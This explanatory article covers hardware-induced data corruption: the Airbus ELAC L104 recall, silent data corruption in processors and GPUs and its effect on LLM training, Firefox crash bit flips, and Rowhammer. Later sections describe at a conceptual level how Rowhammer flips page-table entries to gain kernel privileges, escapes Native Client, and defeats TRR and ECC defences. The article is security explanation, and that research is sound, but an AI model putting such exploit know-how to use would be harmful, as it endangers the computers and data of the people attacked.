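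Four weeks later, after analyzing the event, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls." Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert sent to airlines the same day, identified the vulnerable combination as a type of computer called ELAC B running software version L104. Earlier ELAC B software was unaffected, as was all software for another type, the ELAC E. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

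The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this mandatory through an emergency directive. Astronomy reported that Airbus counted about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide, and that fewer than 100 still needed work on 1 December. The American version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), applied to 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but the FAA estimated that only about 550 had a configuration that might need the change.

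Only Airbus mentioned the Sun. EASA described a malfunction of the ELAC as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB, citing a preliminary assessment by Airbus, used the same phrase for a concern about the design of the ELAC's software. It did not mention radiation. By then, the board's investigators had watched Thales, the ELAC's manufacturer, examine both units in France, and had sent other components to their makers for testing.

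Later documents have added little. In April 2026, EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) allowed airlines to install other unaffected versions of the ELAC but repeated the original wording about the cause. The final directive, EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), took effect on 22 July. In late August, NTSB Reports still described the investigation as ongoing.

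### Was the Sun to blame?

The obvious objection is that the Sun was quiet that day. In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025), two University of Surrey professors who study the effects of radiation on electronics, called Airbus's wording "somewhat puzzling" and wrote that the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude. During a much bigger event on 11 November, their model showed radiation at cruising altitudes briefly reaching almost ten times the normal level. Aviation's Week in Charts (2025), a newsletter whose writers acknowledge that they are not astrophysicists, found the same quiet period in US satellite data and added that nobody had reported a similar upset during the November storm.

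A quiet Sun is good evidence against a solar flare but hardly any against a particle strike. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive constantly, so a cruising aircraft is exposed to plenty of neutrons even on an ordinary day. Mathew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, made the same point to Astronomy. Severe solar storms are brief and rare, so most upsets should happen on ordinary days.

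The lack of upsets in November is also weak evidence. An hour at ten times the normal radiation exposes an aircraft to as much extra radiation as nine normal hours. If normal radiation caused one such upset a month across all the aircraft with L104, those nine hours would add only about 0.01 expected upsets, so the storm could easily pass without one.

Both Airbus texts describe what solar radiation could do to the computer, but neither reports a flare during Flight 1230, so Airbus may not have meant that one hit the flight. Investigators may instead have found a weakness while studying the JetBlue event, and Airbus may have grounded aircraft because a future solar storm could trigger it. That would explain the grounding but not what caused the original upset.

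### How can new software make old hardware more vulnerable?

Software can't stop a neutron, but it affects what happens after one hits. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which each bit in the computer flips, $N$ the number of bits, and $p$ the fraction of flips that lead to a wrong elevator command. The rate of wrong commands is then

$$r = \lambda N p$$

The hardware and the altitude determine $\lambda$. The software largely determines $p$.

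In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes how his team kept $p$ low on the Airbus A380's landing-gear system by storing each critical value three times, with every bit inverted in one copy. The value 0101, for example, would be stored as 0101, 0101 and 1010. If a particle changes the first copy to 1101, the program inverts the third copy back to 0101, checks that it matches the second, and repairs the first. If a later version of the program stored a new 32-bit elevator value only once and used it without checking, there would be 32 more bits whose corruption could move the elevator, even though the same number of particles struck the chip.

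Daniels suspects that something like this happened in L104. He guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and whose data the software did not adequately protect. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggests that L104 might instead take some action under a condition that L103+ never tests for. If that condition depends on a stored bit, flipping the bit could trigger the action when it is not needed. Daniels and Ladkin are both experienced safety engineers, and both make clear that they are speculating. Airbus has not explained the fault. According to Ladkin, Thales told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

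Ladkin also wondered whether the hardware had changed, since EASA's directive told airlines to "replace or modify" the computers. Airbus's alert largely answers this. Mechanics had to replace an ELAC only if it could not accept a software upload or the aircraft had no means of sending one. Otherwise, they could upload L103+ and leave the computer in place. This probably explains why *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) cites unnamed sources saying that roughly 1,000 older jets needed new hardware. The rollback is therefore good evidence that Airbus located the weakness in the software, but it doesn't show whether a particle, a defective part or an ordinary bug triggered the pitch-down on Flight 1230.

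### What would raise or lower confidence?

The best direct evidence would be a record that the computer made at the time. Daniels's landing-gear software counted corrupted values in memory that keeps its contents without power. If ELAC 2 kept a similar log, and it showed a single wrong bit at the moment of the upset, a bit flip would become far more likely than a fault in the program's logic. But as in Schaerbeek, investigators still couldn't tell from the log what flipped the bit.

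Investigators can also try to reproduce the failure. They could feed the inputs from the flight recorder to a healthy ELAC running L104. If it pitched the simulated aircraft down every time, the cause would be an ordinary bug. If only the computer from the JetBlue aircraft did so, or if that computer failed other tests, the likely cause would be defective hardware. A failure that nobody could reproduce would be consistent with a particle strike, but also with a loose connection or a bug that depends on rare timing.

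A more informative test is to flip bits deliberately, as Barr's side did with the Toyota. Investigators could check whether any single flip in L104 reproduces the recorded elevator movement, its duration and the switchover, and whether L103+ survives the same flip. A match on all these details would be hard to dismiss as coincidence, but it would still show only that a flip could have caused the upset.

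Beam tests could then show how often to expect such a pitch-down. Suppose that tests of the ELAC in a neutron beam predicted one per 10 million flight hours, and that aircraft with L104 had flown 20 million hours. Investigators would expect two events, so seeing one would be unremarkable. If the tests predicted one per 10 billion hours, the expected number would be 0.002, and investigators should look much harder for another cause.

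Patterns across many aircraft would help most. Particle upsets should be more common at high altitudes and nearer the poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection, and they should rarely recur in the same computer. A hardware defect would cause repeated failures in the same unit or production batch, as happened at Qantas, while a bug would appear under particular flight conditions. But only one event with L104 is publicly known, which is too few to show a pattern. It is statistically compatible with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same amount of flying. Airlines have since removed L104 from the affected aircraft, so ordinary flights are unlikely to produce more events.

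## What happens when a processor miscalculates without reporting it?

A particle strike usually causes a single error in a healthy chip, but a defective processor can return the same wrong answer every time a program repeats a calculation, without logging an error. Engineers call such unreported errors silent data corruption. Often the defect affects only one core (an independent processing unit on the chip), and the other cores work correctly.

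*SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google paper on processor testing, distinguishes these electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips, from logic bugs, which are design mistakes that affect every chip built to that design. It adds that silent corruption is often more dangerous than a crash, because most server software can recover from a crash but not from wrong data that nobody has noticed.

### Why a core can fail on some numbers only

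A digital circuit's output is guaranteed to be valid only after a specified delay, so the processor's clock has to allow for the slowest case. At 3 GHz, an adder has about 333 picoseconds to finish. Suppose a weak transistor has slowed one core's adder, so that a carry through all 64 columns takes 340 picoseconds. Adding 1 to 2 needs no carry, so the core still gets 3. But adding 1 to a number whose lowest 63 bits are all 1s sends a carry all the way to the top bit, and the core stores the wrong value for that bit because the carry hasn't arrived yet.

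Lowering the voltage makes transistors switch more slowly, and temperature also affects their speed. The same addition can therefore give the right answer at one voltage and temperature and the wrong answer at another. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) lists timing errors among the known causes, along with imperfectly etched transistors and wear, which is worst in the parts of a chip that programs use most.

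Factory tests can't cover every combination of inputs and operating conditions. A tester that checked a billion pairs of 64-bit numbers every second for a year would cover about one in $10^{22}$ of the possible pairs, for one instruction at one temperature and voltage. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on selected test patterns, and a defect that appears only with unusual data can go undetected. Factory tests also can't detect defects that develop later through wear.

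### Google's mercurial cores and Facebook's core 59

Two papers brought the problem to wide notice in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google had found a few defective cores, which it called "mercurial", per several thousand machines. It did not give exact rates, for business reasons. One core made consistent mistakes in AES, a standard encryption method, so it could correctly decrypt its own output, but any other core that tried got gibberish. A program that checked its work by encrypting and decrypting a file on that core would have found no error.

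Dixit's team at Facebook (now Meta) tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors. In one case, they traced a database's missing files to a single faulty instruction.

Facebook kept the files compressed. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size with a function that raises a number to a power, and checked that the size was greater than zero. On one machine, the function sometimes returned 0 for a file that wasn't empty. The software then skipped the file, so it never reached the output database.

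The failures looked random because the job ran many threads at once. When the engineers ran a single thread, the errors always came from core 59, and only for certain numbers. That core correctly gave 142 as the whole-number part of $1.1^{52}$, but it gave 0 for $1.1^{53}$. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), Meta's follow-up paper, gives the correct value as 156.24. The engineers extracted 430,000 lines of assembly code from the original program, cut them down to 60 that still failed, and stepped through those to find the faulty instruction.

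The function computes $x^y$ as $2^{y \log_2 x}$, so an error in an early step can change the answer by almost any amount. For $1.1^{107}$, core 59 returned 32,809 instead of 26,854. The difference of 5,955 is not a power of two, so a single flipped bit in the final answer, as in Schaerbeek, can't explain it.

### How many processors are defective?

Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* puts the rate of silent data errors at about one machine in 1,000. At that rate, a job running on 10,000 unscreened machines would use about ten defective ones. According to Computer Architecture Today, manufacturers aim for no more than 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips, and close to zero in chips for cars.

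Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* cites a lower figure from Alibaba, 361 defective parts per million. The gap is smaller than it looks if Alibaba counted processors and the other figure counts machines, because many servers have two processors.

All these figures depend on how well the tests work. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) added checks on individual instructions to existing test programs and ran them on over 3,000 servers. The new checks found 39% more defective servers than the programs' own checks did. The programs' own checks therefore missed at least 28% of the defective servers, so the published rates are probably too low.

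GPUs, which perform most of the computation in AI training, have similar defects. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's data centres. Some failed only in certain operations, number formats or ranges of values. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked normal.

ByteDance now looks for such GPUs by replaying the exact training steps that went wrong and comparing the results with those from healthy machines. It has found 40 this way. Three generic test tools caught between 20% and 37.5% of the defective GPUs. Replay caught all of them, but this result is partly circular because ByteDance had used replay to identify them. When the researchers introduced artificial faults, replay caught 91%.

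Sources differ on when the defects arise. Semiconductor Engineering reports that about 80% are believed to be present when the chip leaves the factory. At ByteDance, only 25% of cases were found before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. A defect found late may have been present from the start and gone unnoticed until the chip processed data that triggered it. But Zheng and colleagues also saw error rates rise once a GPU had started to fail, and the manufacturer's analysis pointed to gradual changes in electrical resistance. These findings are good evidence that ageing causes at least some of the defects.

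### Why some wrong bits matter more than others

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format has one sign bit $s$, eight bits for an exponent $E$ and 23 bits for a fraction $f$. Its value is normally

$$(-1)^s \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{23}}\right) \times 2^{E-127}$$

The number 0.75 is $1.5 \times 2^{-1}$, so $E$ is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping one bit of it can have very different results:

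| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.75000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about $4 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Highest exponent bit | about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$ |

The last value is close to the largest that the format can hold. If a program squares it, the result overflows to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Any ordinary arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so one bad value can spread through a whole calculation. Much AI training uses a 16-bit format called BF16, in which eight of the 16 bits are exponent bits, so half of all random flips would hit the exponent. (Attackers who use Rowhammer on AI models can aim for those bits.)

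A defective arithmetic unit can get several bits wrong at once, and the size of the errors varies widely. When Zheng's team multiplied matrices on three faulty GPUs, one GPU's errors were below 0.001 and another's were around 10,000.

### What a faulty machine does to a model in training

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy machine. Both machines in each pair trained identical language models, with every operation in a fixed order. Healthy machines therefore agreed exactly, so any difference within a pair had to come from the defect.

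At each step, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to adjust each of the model's weights. Ma's team measured the error as

$$\frac{\lVert g' - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g'$ is the faulty machine's gradient, $g$ is the healthy one's, and the bars denote the length of the list treated as a vector. After every step, they copied the healthy weights to the faulty machine so that errors could not build up. The largest error at any step on any machine was 5.1%. For the median machine, the worst step was off by 0.8%.

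Some values inside the calculation were much further off. On one machine, the average relative error among the wrong values reached almost $10^{13}$, yet the gradient it computed was never off by more than 1.7%. The two figures come from separate experiments. A relative error can also be enormous when the correct value is close to zero, and such a value may hardly affect the total.

The researchers then stopped copying the weights. The faulty machines' weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy ones, although the loss, the usual measure of training progress, looked almost identical. One machine matched its partner exactly for about 450 steps and then quickly diverged. Most machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that the errors mainly push training onto a different path, and that the training problem determines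 how fast the paths separate.

Drift alone doesn't mean the model is worse. The team also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines, the errors changed its answers no more than reshuffling the training data did. But on one machine, the loss spiked near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the resulting model scored 0%, compared with 91% on the healthy machine. Random guessing would have scored better, so the model had presumably stopped producing valid answers. Two other machines had earlier spikes and recovered.

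These experiments trained each model entirely on one faulty machine. A large training run averages gradients from many machines, so if one machine in 1,000 is off by 5%, the average is off by only about 0.005%. Averaging gives little protection against a value like $10^{38}$, which is still $10^{35}$ after division by 1,000. In the experiments, one machine rarely made errors when the researchers checked every part of the calculation, but it made them at every step when they checked less often, which let the chips work harder.

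Ma's team saw no loss spikes when they trained models from scratch. But in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, and they saw loss spikes, spreading NaNs and weights that diverged permanently. Recomputing the latest step after a suspicious update largely prevented the damage.

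### How often do AI developers see it?

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs and attributed six interruptions over 54 days to silent corruption, an average of one every nine days. Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while training Gemini. Ma and colleagues cite both figures from the developers' own reports.

Meta's rate works out at about 290 FIT per GPU. If those GPUs had the 100 FIT of silent errors from neutrons estimated earlier for Google's processors, they would have had about two such errors in the same period, so particle strikes could explain some of the six. But the count covers only errors that stopped the job and that engineers diagnosed, so it would miss small errors that only changed the weights slightly.

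Diagnosis is difficult because the symptoms look like software bugs. ByteDance's engineers once restarted training ten times from the same saved copy of a model. The loss spiked at varying steps in six of the runs, and the other four ran normally. A bug in the code would usually have caused a spike at the same step each time, so they suspected the hardware. In another case, a faulty GPU miscalculated a remainder, and the program crashed later, in a correct line of code that used the result to look something up.

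### Firefox crashes

Home computers rarely get this kind of scrutiny, but web browsers send crash reports. In 2026 Gabriele Svelto, a Firefox engineer, wrote on Mastodon that hardware defects cause up to 10% of the browser's crashes.

Svelto's method starts with the address a program was trying to use when it crashed. Suppose the address should have been 5,000, but a bit flip added $2^{40}$ to it. The program would then try to use memory it doesn't have, and the operating system would stop it. Svelto's software flips each bit of the bad address in turn. If a flip produces an address the program was using, the software marks the crash as a possible bit flip.

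Firefox received about 470,000 crash reports in one week, and the software marked about 25,000 of them, or 5.3%. Svelto thinks the method is conservative and the true number is at least twice as high, which gives the 10%. Leaving out crashes caused by a lack of memory or other resources raises his estimate to about 15%. Only the 5.3% was measured, and the higher figures depend on his judgement of how much the method misses.

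Firefox's memory test provides some independent support. After a crash, the browser can spend up to three seconds writing patterns to as much as 1 GiB of the computer's memory and reading them back. The test found one real hardware problem for every two crashes marked as bit flips. That is surprisingly often, because on a computer with 16 GiB the test covers about 6% of the memory and should usually miss a single bad bit in a random place. Perhaps many of these computers have more widespread faults, or the test tends to reuse memory that the crashed browser has just released. It would help to know how often the test finds bad memory after crashes that Svelto's software did not mark.

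The method can mistake a software bug for a bit flip, because some bugs also shift an address by a power of two, though Svelto says such false alarms are rare. It misses flips that change only a letter or a pixel. It also misses many flips in code written in the language Rust, whose safety checks often stop the program before a bad address appears. The reports come only from users who choose to send them, and Svelto has not yet published a full analysis.

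Svelto's percentages are also shares of crashes, so they don't show how many computers have bad memory. If 1% of computers had bad memory and crashed ten times as often as the rest, they would produce about 9% of all crashes. Firefox's reports don't identify users, so he can't easily count the machines involved. He found that the errors were much more common on older machines, which suggests wear, and he thinks cosmic rays cause a vanishingly small share.

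Svelto's team stopped counting the bugs that occurred only on Raptor Lake, a recent family of Intel processors, because there were so many. One person who replied to him had a computer that failed only when idle. It stayed stable under heavy load, so it passed every memory test, and the owner replaced all the other components before trying a new processor.

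## How can reading one part of memory change another?

With Rowhammer, one program can change another's data just by reading its own memory fast enough, whereas a defective core corrupts only the work of programs that use it. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) gave the first detailed public account of the effect.

### Rows, activation and refresh

The cells in a DRAM chip form a grid. A single wire, the wordline, controls the transistor switches of every cell in a row. To read anything in a row, the chip raises the voltage on that row's wordline, which connects each cell's capacitor to circuits that sense the charge. Engineers call this activating the row. Sensing drains the capacitors, so the circuits immediately write the values back. On a typical 2-gigabyte module of the early 2010s, a row holds 8 kilobytes, so reading one byte activates 65,536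 cells.

While the row stays open, further reads use the copy in the sensing circuits and don't change the wordline's voltage. The chip has to lower that voltage before it can open another row in the same part of the chip.

Capacitors leak charge, so in DDR3, the standard memory of that period, the memory controller refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Refreshing a row is electrically the same as activating it. Activating a row therefore restores its charge, so a program that activates one row constantly puts only the rows beside it at risk. Engineers call the activated row the aggressor and the disturbed rows its victims.

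On many DDR3 modules, opening and closing a row takes about 48 nanoseconds. The number of activations that fit between two refreshes is then at most

$$\frac{64\ \text{ms}}{48\ \text{ns}} \approx 1.3\ \text{million}$$

An effect too small to matter once can matter after a million repetitions. In the earlier alpha-particle example, a stored 1 reads as a 0 once the DRAM cell has lost 12.5 femtocoulombs, or about 78,000 electrons. The cell would lose that much over 1.3 million activations if it lost one extra electron every 17 activations.

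### How the charge gets out

Kim's team showed that the changing voltage on the wordline causes the errors. Opening and closing a row many times produced errors elsewhere, whether they were reading or writing, but opening it once and then reading it many times produced none.

Researchers suggested three explanations for how reading one row of memory can change another, though they did not examine the transistors themselves. A changing voltage on one row's wordline could induce a small voltage on the next, partly opening the switches in that row and letting charge escape. Unwanted conducting paths, called bridges, could connect parts of the chip that should be separate. Or the constant switching could drive energetic electrons into neighbouring rows and alter the stored charge or damage the transistors there. At least one major manufacturer confirmed that these were possible causes.

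*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes two main mechanisms that later device studies identified. One is the coupling between wordlines. In the other, electrons move through the silicon with the help of traps, tiny defects that can hold an electron. When the aggressor's wordline goes high, traps near it capture electrons. When it goes low, the traps release the electrons, and some drift into a neighbouring cell's capacitor. Electrons are negatively charged, so they lower the capacitor's voltage and can turn a 1 into a 0.

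That applies to about half the cells in a victim row, those that share a patch of silicon with a cell in the aggressor row. The aggressor's wordline passes close to the other cells without sharing silicon with them. Its electric field pulls electrons out of their capacitors, and not all of them return when the voltage drops, so a 0 can become a 1. Tests on real DDR4 chips, the generation after DDR3, found the two kinds of flip at alternating positions along the row, as expected from this layout.

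The theory fitted less well when researchers activated the rows on both sides of a victim row. Existing models predicted that this would suppress flips from 0 to 1, but real chips flipped in both directions, and flips from 0 to 1 needed fewer activations. The 2026 simulations reproduce both directions by placing the traps in different positions in different cells. If that explanation is right, few cells should flip both ways, and only 1.5% to 6.8% of the affected positions on the tested modules did. But nobody has yet reported a direct comparison of the number of traps on each side of a cell, so part of the explanation is still inference.

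Two of Kim's other findings help explain why vulnerable cells are hard to spot. First, most vulnerable cells are not the leakiest ones. The team left three modules without a refresh for ten seconds and found about a million leaky cells in each, but only 700, 220 and 19 of these were also vulnerable to repeated activation. Second, whether a cell flips depends on the data around it. One module had about 1.3 million errors when its rows alternated between all 0s and all 1s, but only 112,000 when every row held the same value.

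Later researchers found a related effect, RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time disturbs its neighbours. It needs far fewer activations than Rowhammer.

### Which modules were affected?

Kim and colleagues tested 129 DDR3 modules made between 2008 and 2014 by three large manufacturers, using equipment that could open a row every 55 nanoseconds. They caused errors in 110 of the modules. The earliest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. Most of the 19 modules without errors were among their manufacturers' oldest.

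Errors jumped at certain manufacturing dates and then gradually declined, rather than rising steadily. Of the two newest modules from one manufacturer, one had a single error and the other had none. The team's explanation is that each new manufacturing process packed cells more tightly and was unreliable until manufacturers improved it. The team had to use dates as a rough guide to circuit size because manufacturers did not disclose it.

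The smallest number of activations that caused a flip was 139,000, about a tenth of the number that fit between refreshes. In two other modules, the minimums were 155,000 and 284,000. The team measured this threshold only on these three modules, which had been picked for their many errors, so the results are not an average for DDR3. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 could flip.

Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells can disturb one another, and they tested for it. But one published test, called the "hammer", writes to each cell only a thousand times, so a chip that first fails after 139,000 activations would pass.

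The effect also appeared on ordinary computers. Kim's team wrote a short program that only read from memory and needed no special privileges. It made sure its reads reached the DRAM instead of stopping at the processor's cache. On one Intel machine, the program caused almost 23,000 bit flips over two tests in a 2-gigabyte module. On an AMD machine, which accessed memory about half as fast, the same module had 59 flips.

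### Why the threshold has fallen

Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting RowHammer*, repeated the measurements on 1,580 chips from 300 modules. (The lead author, Jeremie Kim, had also worked on the 2014 paper, whose lead author was Yoongu Kim.) They switched off all the protections they could and activated the rows on both sides of each victim. These are the lowest counts they found, per aggressor row:

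| Memory type | Older chips | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 69,200 | 22,400 |
| DDR4 | 17,500 | 10,000 |
| LPDDR4 (for phones and other mobile devices) | 16,800 | 4,800 |

The 4,800 figure counts activations of each of two rows, so the total is 9,600, and activating both neighbours is more effective than activating one. The 29-fold drop from the 139,000 of 2014 therefore overstates how much more vulnerable memory became. It is safer to compare figures within each row of the table, where the threshold fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 3.5. Still, 9,600 activations take only about half a millisecond.

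Graphics memory is vulnerable too. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that flipping a bit on an NVIDIA A6000 took at least about 12,300 activations, based on only eight flips. For DDR5, the current generation of main memory, *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) gives a threshold of around 500, which is speculative rather than measured. DDR5 refreshes its rows every 32 milliseconds, according to *PVAC* (2026). That halves the time available for activations, but at 48 nanoseconds each, about 670,000 still fit. If the threshold were near 500, ordinary programs could often exceed it by accident.

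The shrinking that made DRAM less sensitive to particles also made Rowhammer worse. Smaller cells are closer together and hold less charge, so they disturb each other more easily.

### How Rowhammer differs from a particle strike

No program can affect when a neutron arrives or which cell it hits, but Rowhammer flips occur only when software activates some row often enough, and they tend to recur in the same places. When Kim's team ran the same test ten times on three modules, 73% to 78% of the cells that flipped at all flipped every time, and only 3% to 5% flipped just once. *HammerSim* (2026) reports a similar pattern on DDR4, where the number of different cells that flipped levelled off over 1,000 rounds of testing.

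*Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023), a study of the stacked memory used beside some processors, found that the number of activations needed to flip a bit could change significantly for the same row from one test to the next. An attacker can therefore predict where a bit will flip more reliably than when it will flip.

An attacker benefits greatly from knowing which bits can flip. The laptop in the earlier estimate would have one upset in about 730 years at sea level. If its 16 chips hold a gigabit each, it has about 17 billion bits, so an attacker would wait more than 10 trillion years on average for a particle-like upset to flip one particular bit. With Rowhammer, the attacker can't flip every bit, because most cells never flip. But they can find out which cells in their own memory do flip, and try to get something valuable stored in a useful one.

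This also makes a failure rate in FIT almost meaningless for Rowhammer, because the same module could go for years without a bit flip under one program and have thousands in a day under another. We can therefore learn very little from past failures about what a program written to cause flips could do.

### How a reliability problem became a security problem

Kim and colleagues had predicted that, with some engineering effort, an attacker might use the flips to take control of a computer. Seaborn and Dullien, members of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, showed that this was possible. *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges* (2015) describes how their program, which had no special permissions, gained access to all the physical memory of a Linux computer.

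Their attack worked because the computer stores its access rules in the memory that those rules protect. The operating system divides memory into pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, and keeps a page table for each program. Each entry in the table links one of the program's addresses to a numbered page of physical memory and records whether the program may write there. The processor follows these entries whenever the program uses memory. Programs can't normally change the entries, because only the operating system may write to the pages that hold them, but those pages are stored in the same DRAM as the programs' own data.

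Suppose an entry gives a program permission to write to page 5,000, which is 1001110001000 in binary. If the fourth digit from the right flips to 0, the entry gives the program permission to write to page 4,992 instead. If that page holds one of the program's own page tables, the program can write new entries that give it access to any page. The processor works correctly throughout, but it is checking each access against a table that contains a wrong entry.

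Most flips would not help an attacker. For example, a flip in a high digit of an address could make it point to a page beyond the end of the computer's memory. An attacker who depended on particles would have to use whatever flip occurred, but Rowhammer's flips are repeatable, so Seaborn and Dullien could check in advance whether a flip would be useful.

Their second attack escaped from Native Client, a Google system that inspected a program's machine code before running it and rejected anything unsafe. A bit flip after the inspection could turn a safe sequence of instructions into an unsafe one. The attack could use 13% of the possible flips in the sequence it targeted, and the attacking program could read its own code to see whether one of them had happened.

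Seaborn and Dullien caused bit flips on 15 of 29 laptops. On one of the 15, this took less than five minutes. They warned that the sample, which included 16 laptops of the same model, was not representative. They also warned that a laptop without flips might still be vulnerable.

Memory makers already knew about Rowhammer, and some had begun to protect against it. Seaborn and Dullien thought the makers might have considered it only a reliability problem, too difficult to exploit. Researchers had shown as early as 2003 that even random bit flips could let a program break out of the Java virtual machine, which is meant to confine it. In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim call the effect perhaps the first case in which a circuit-level failure created a practical and widespread security vulnerability. Manufacturers have since added more protections, and attackers have repeatedly found ways around them.

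### The premise that fails

Seaborn and Dullien wrote that many layers of software security depend on the assumption that "the contents of memory locations don't change unless the locations are written to." Kim's team had stated the same idea as two rules, both of which Rowhammer breaks: reading should change nothing, and writing should change only the address written to.

Proofs about software depend on the assumption too. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), have proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. According to seL4's proof statement, this includes a property called integrity, meaning that nobody can change data without permission. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists correct hardware among the conditions.

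A post on the seL4 mailing list explains what this means for programs running on top of the kernel. The proof allows such a program to do almost anything to the memory it can access, in any order, but nothing to memory that the hardware keeps from it. If $M(a)$ is the content of address $a$ before the program runs, $M'(a)$ is its content afterwards, and $W$ is the set of addresses that the program may change, then the proof relies on

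$$M'(a) = M(a) \quad \text{for every } a \notin W$$

On a vulnerable module, $a$ may be in the row next to one that the program is reading. The equation can then be false even though the program used only addresses it was allowed to use. The theorem is still valid, since it guarantees integrity only if the hardware behaves as described. But that condition is false on this computer, so the proof no longer gives any reason to believe that the data are safe. This does not imply that anyone has broken into seL4 this way. Naseredini and Berger argue that standard methods of reasoning about isolation need a model of memory that includes these distant effects.

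Another response is to change the memory's specification. The LPDDR4 standard has a field for the "Maximum Activate Count", the number of times a row can safely be activated before its neighbours need a refresh. This is close to the data-sheet limit imagined earlier, except that the memory controller is responsible for respecting it, not programmers.

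## Why have defences against Rowhammer kept failing?

Since 2015, hardware makers have tried several ways to protect data by enforcing a limit on activations. Most stopped the attacks known at the time, but each depended on an assumption about the memory or the attacker that researchers later showed to be false.

### Refreshing everything more often

The first defence was to refresh memory more often, which Apple and other computer makers did through firmware updates in 2015. This works only if an attacker can't activate a row enough times between refreshes to flip bits in nearby rows. Doubling DDR3's refresh rate still left time for about 670,000 activations, and tests in 2014 had already found a module in which only 139,000 were enough. Protecting that module would have required almost ten times the standard refresh rate.

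Newer chips physically cannot refresh their rows often enough to prevent Rowhammer. In the weakest DDR4 chips tested in 2020, a total of 20,000 activations could flip a bit. That many activations take about a millisecond, so such a chip would have to refresh its rows 67 times as often as normal. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip already spends about 4.5% of its time on refreshes, so refreshing 67 times as often would take about 300% of its time.

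### Watching the busiest rows

Memory makers then tried to refresh only the rows in danger. They equipped DDR4 chips with Target Row Refresh (TRR), which looks for rows that a program activates often and refreshes their neighbours early. *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRR trackers can typically track 4 to 28 rows in each bank, a section of the chip with many thousands of rows. Some designs sample rows at random instead.

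A small tracker is enough if an attacker uses only one or two rows, as the early attacks did. In 2020, the TRRespass attack overwhelmed the tracker by activating many rows, so that it missed some of the dangerous ones. *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* (Jattke, 2025) reports that TRR was then known to fail on roughly a third of devices.

TRRespass activated all its rows equally often. Jattke and his colleagues dropped that restriction in their 2022 attack, Blacksmith, and flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules they tested. The worst module had about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

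DRAM makers had kept the details of TRR secret, but researchers could work them out by experiment. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* argues that TRR's behaviour is not random enough, so anyone who understands a particular design can find memory accesses that get past it.

### Which rows are neighbours?

Early defences also relied on the assumption that activating a row disturbs only the rows next to it. In 2021, Google researchers disclosed Half-Double, which flips bits two rows away from the row that the attacker activates most. TRR can contribute to these flips because refreshing a row activates it. When a chip repeatedly refreshes the row beside an aggressor, it also disturbs the row beyond.

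Refreshing two rows on each side of a hammered row doesn't fully protect nearby rows, because refreshing the outer row disturbs the row beyond it. Some newer designs therefore refresh more distant rows too, with a probability that falls with distance.

The memory controller, which in modern computers is part of the processor, can also try to protect neighbouring rows, but it may not have the information to identify them. In *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?*, an Intel article, Cojocar and Leong (2026) explain that memory makers scramble the order of rows inside a chip and replace defective rows with spares. For example, a controller might refresh row 101 to protect it from row 100, even though the row physically beside row 100 is row 356.

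### Error correction

Engineers designed error-correcting code (ECC) memory for random faults. A common type repairs one wrong bit in each group and detects two, but three can make it change a correct bit or miss the error. This is adequate as long as several bits rarely flip in the same group, but Rowhammer can make that happen. Cojocar and Leong cite successful attacks on ECC in DDR3 (ECCploit) and DDR4 (ECC.fail).

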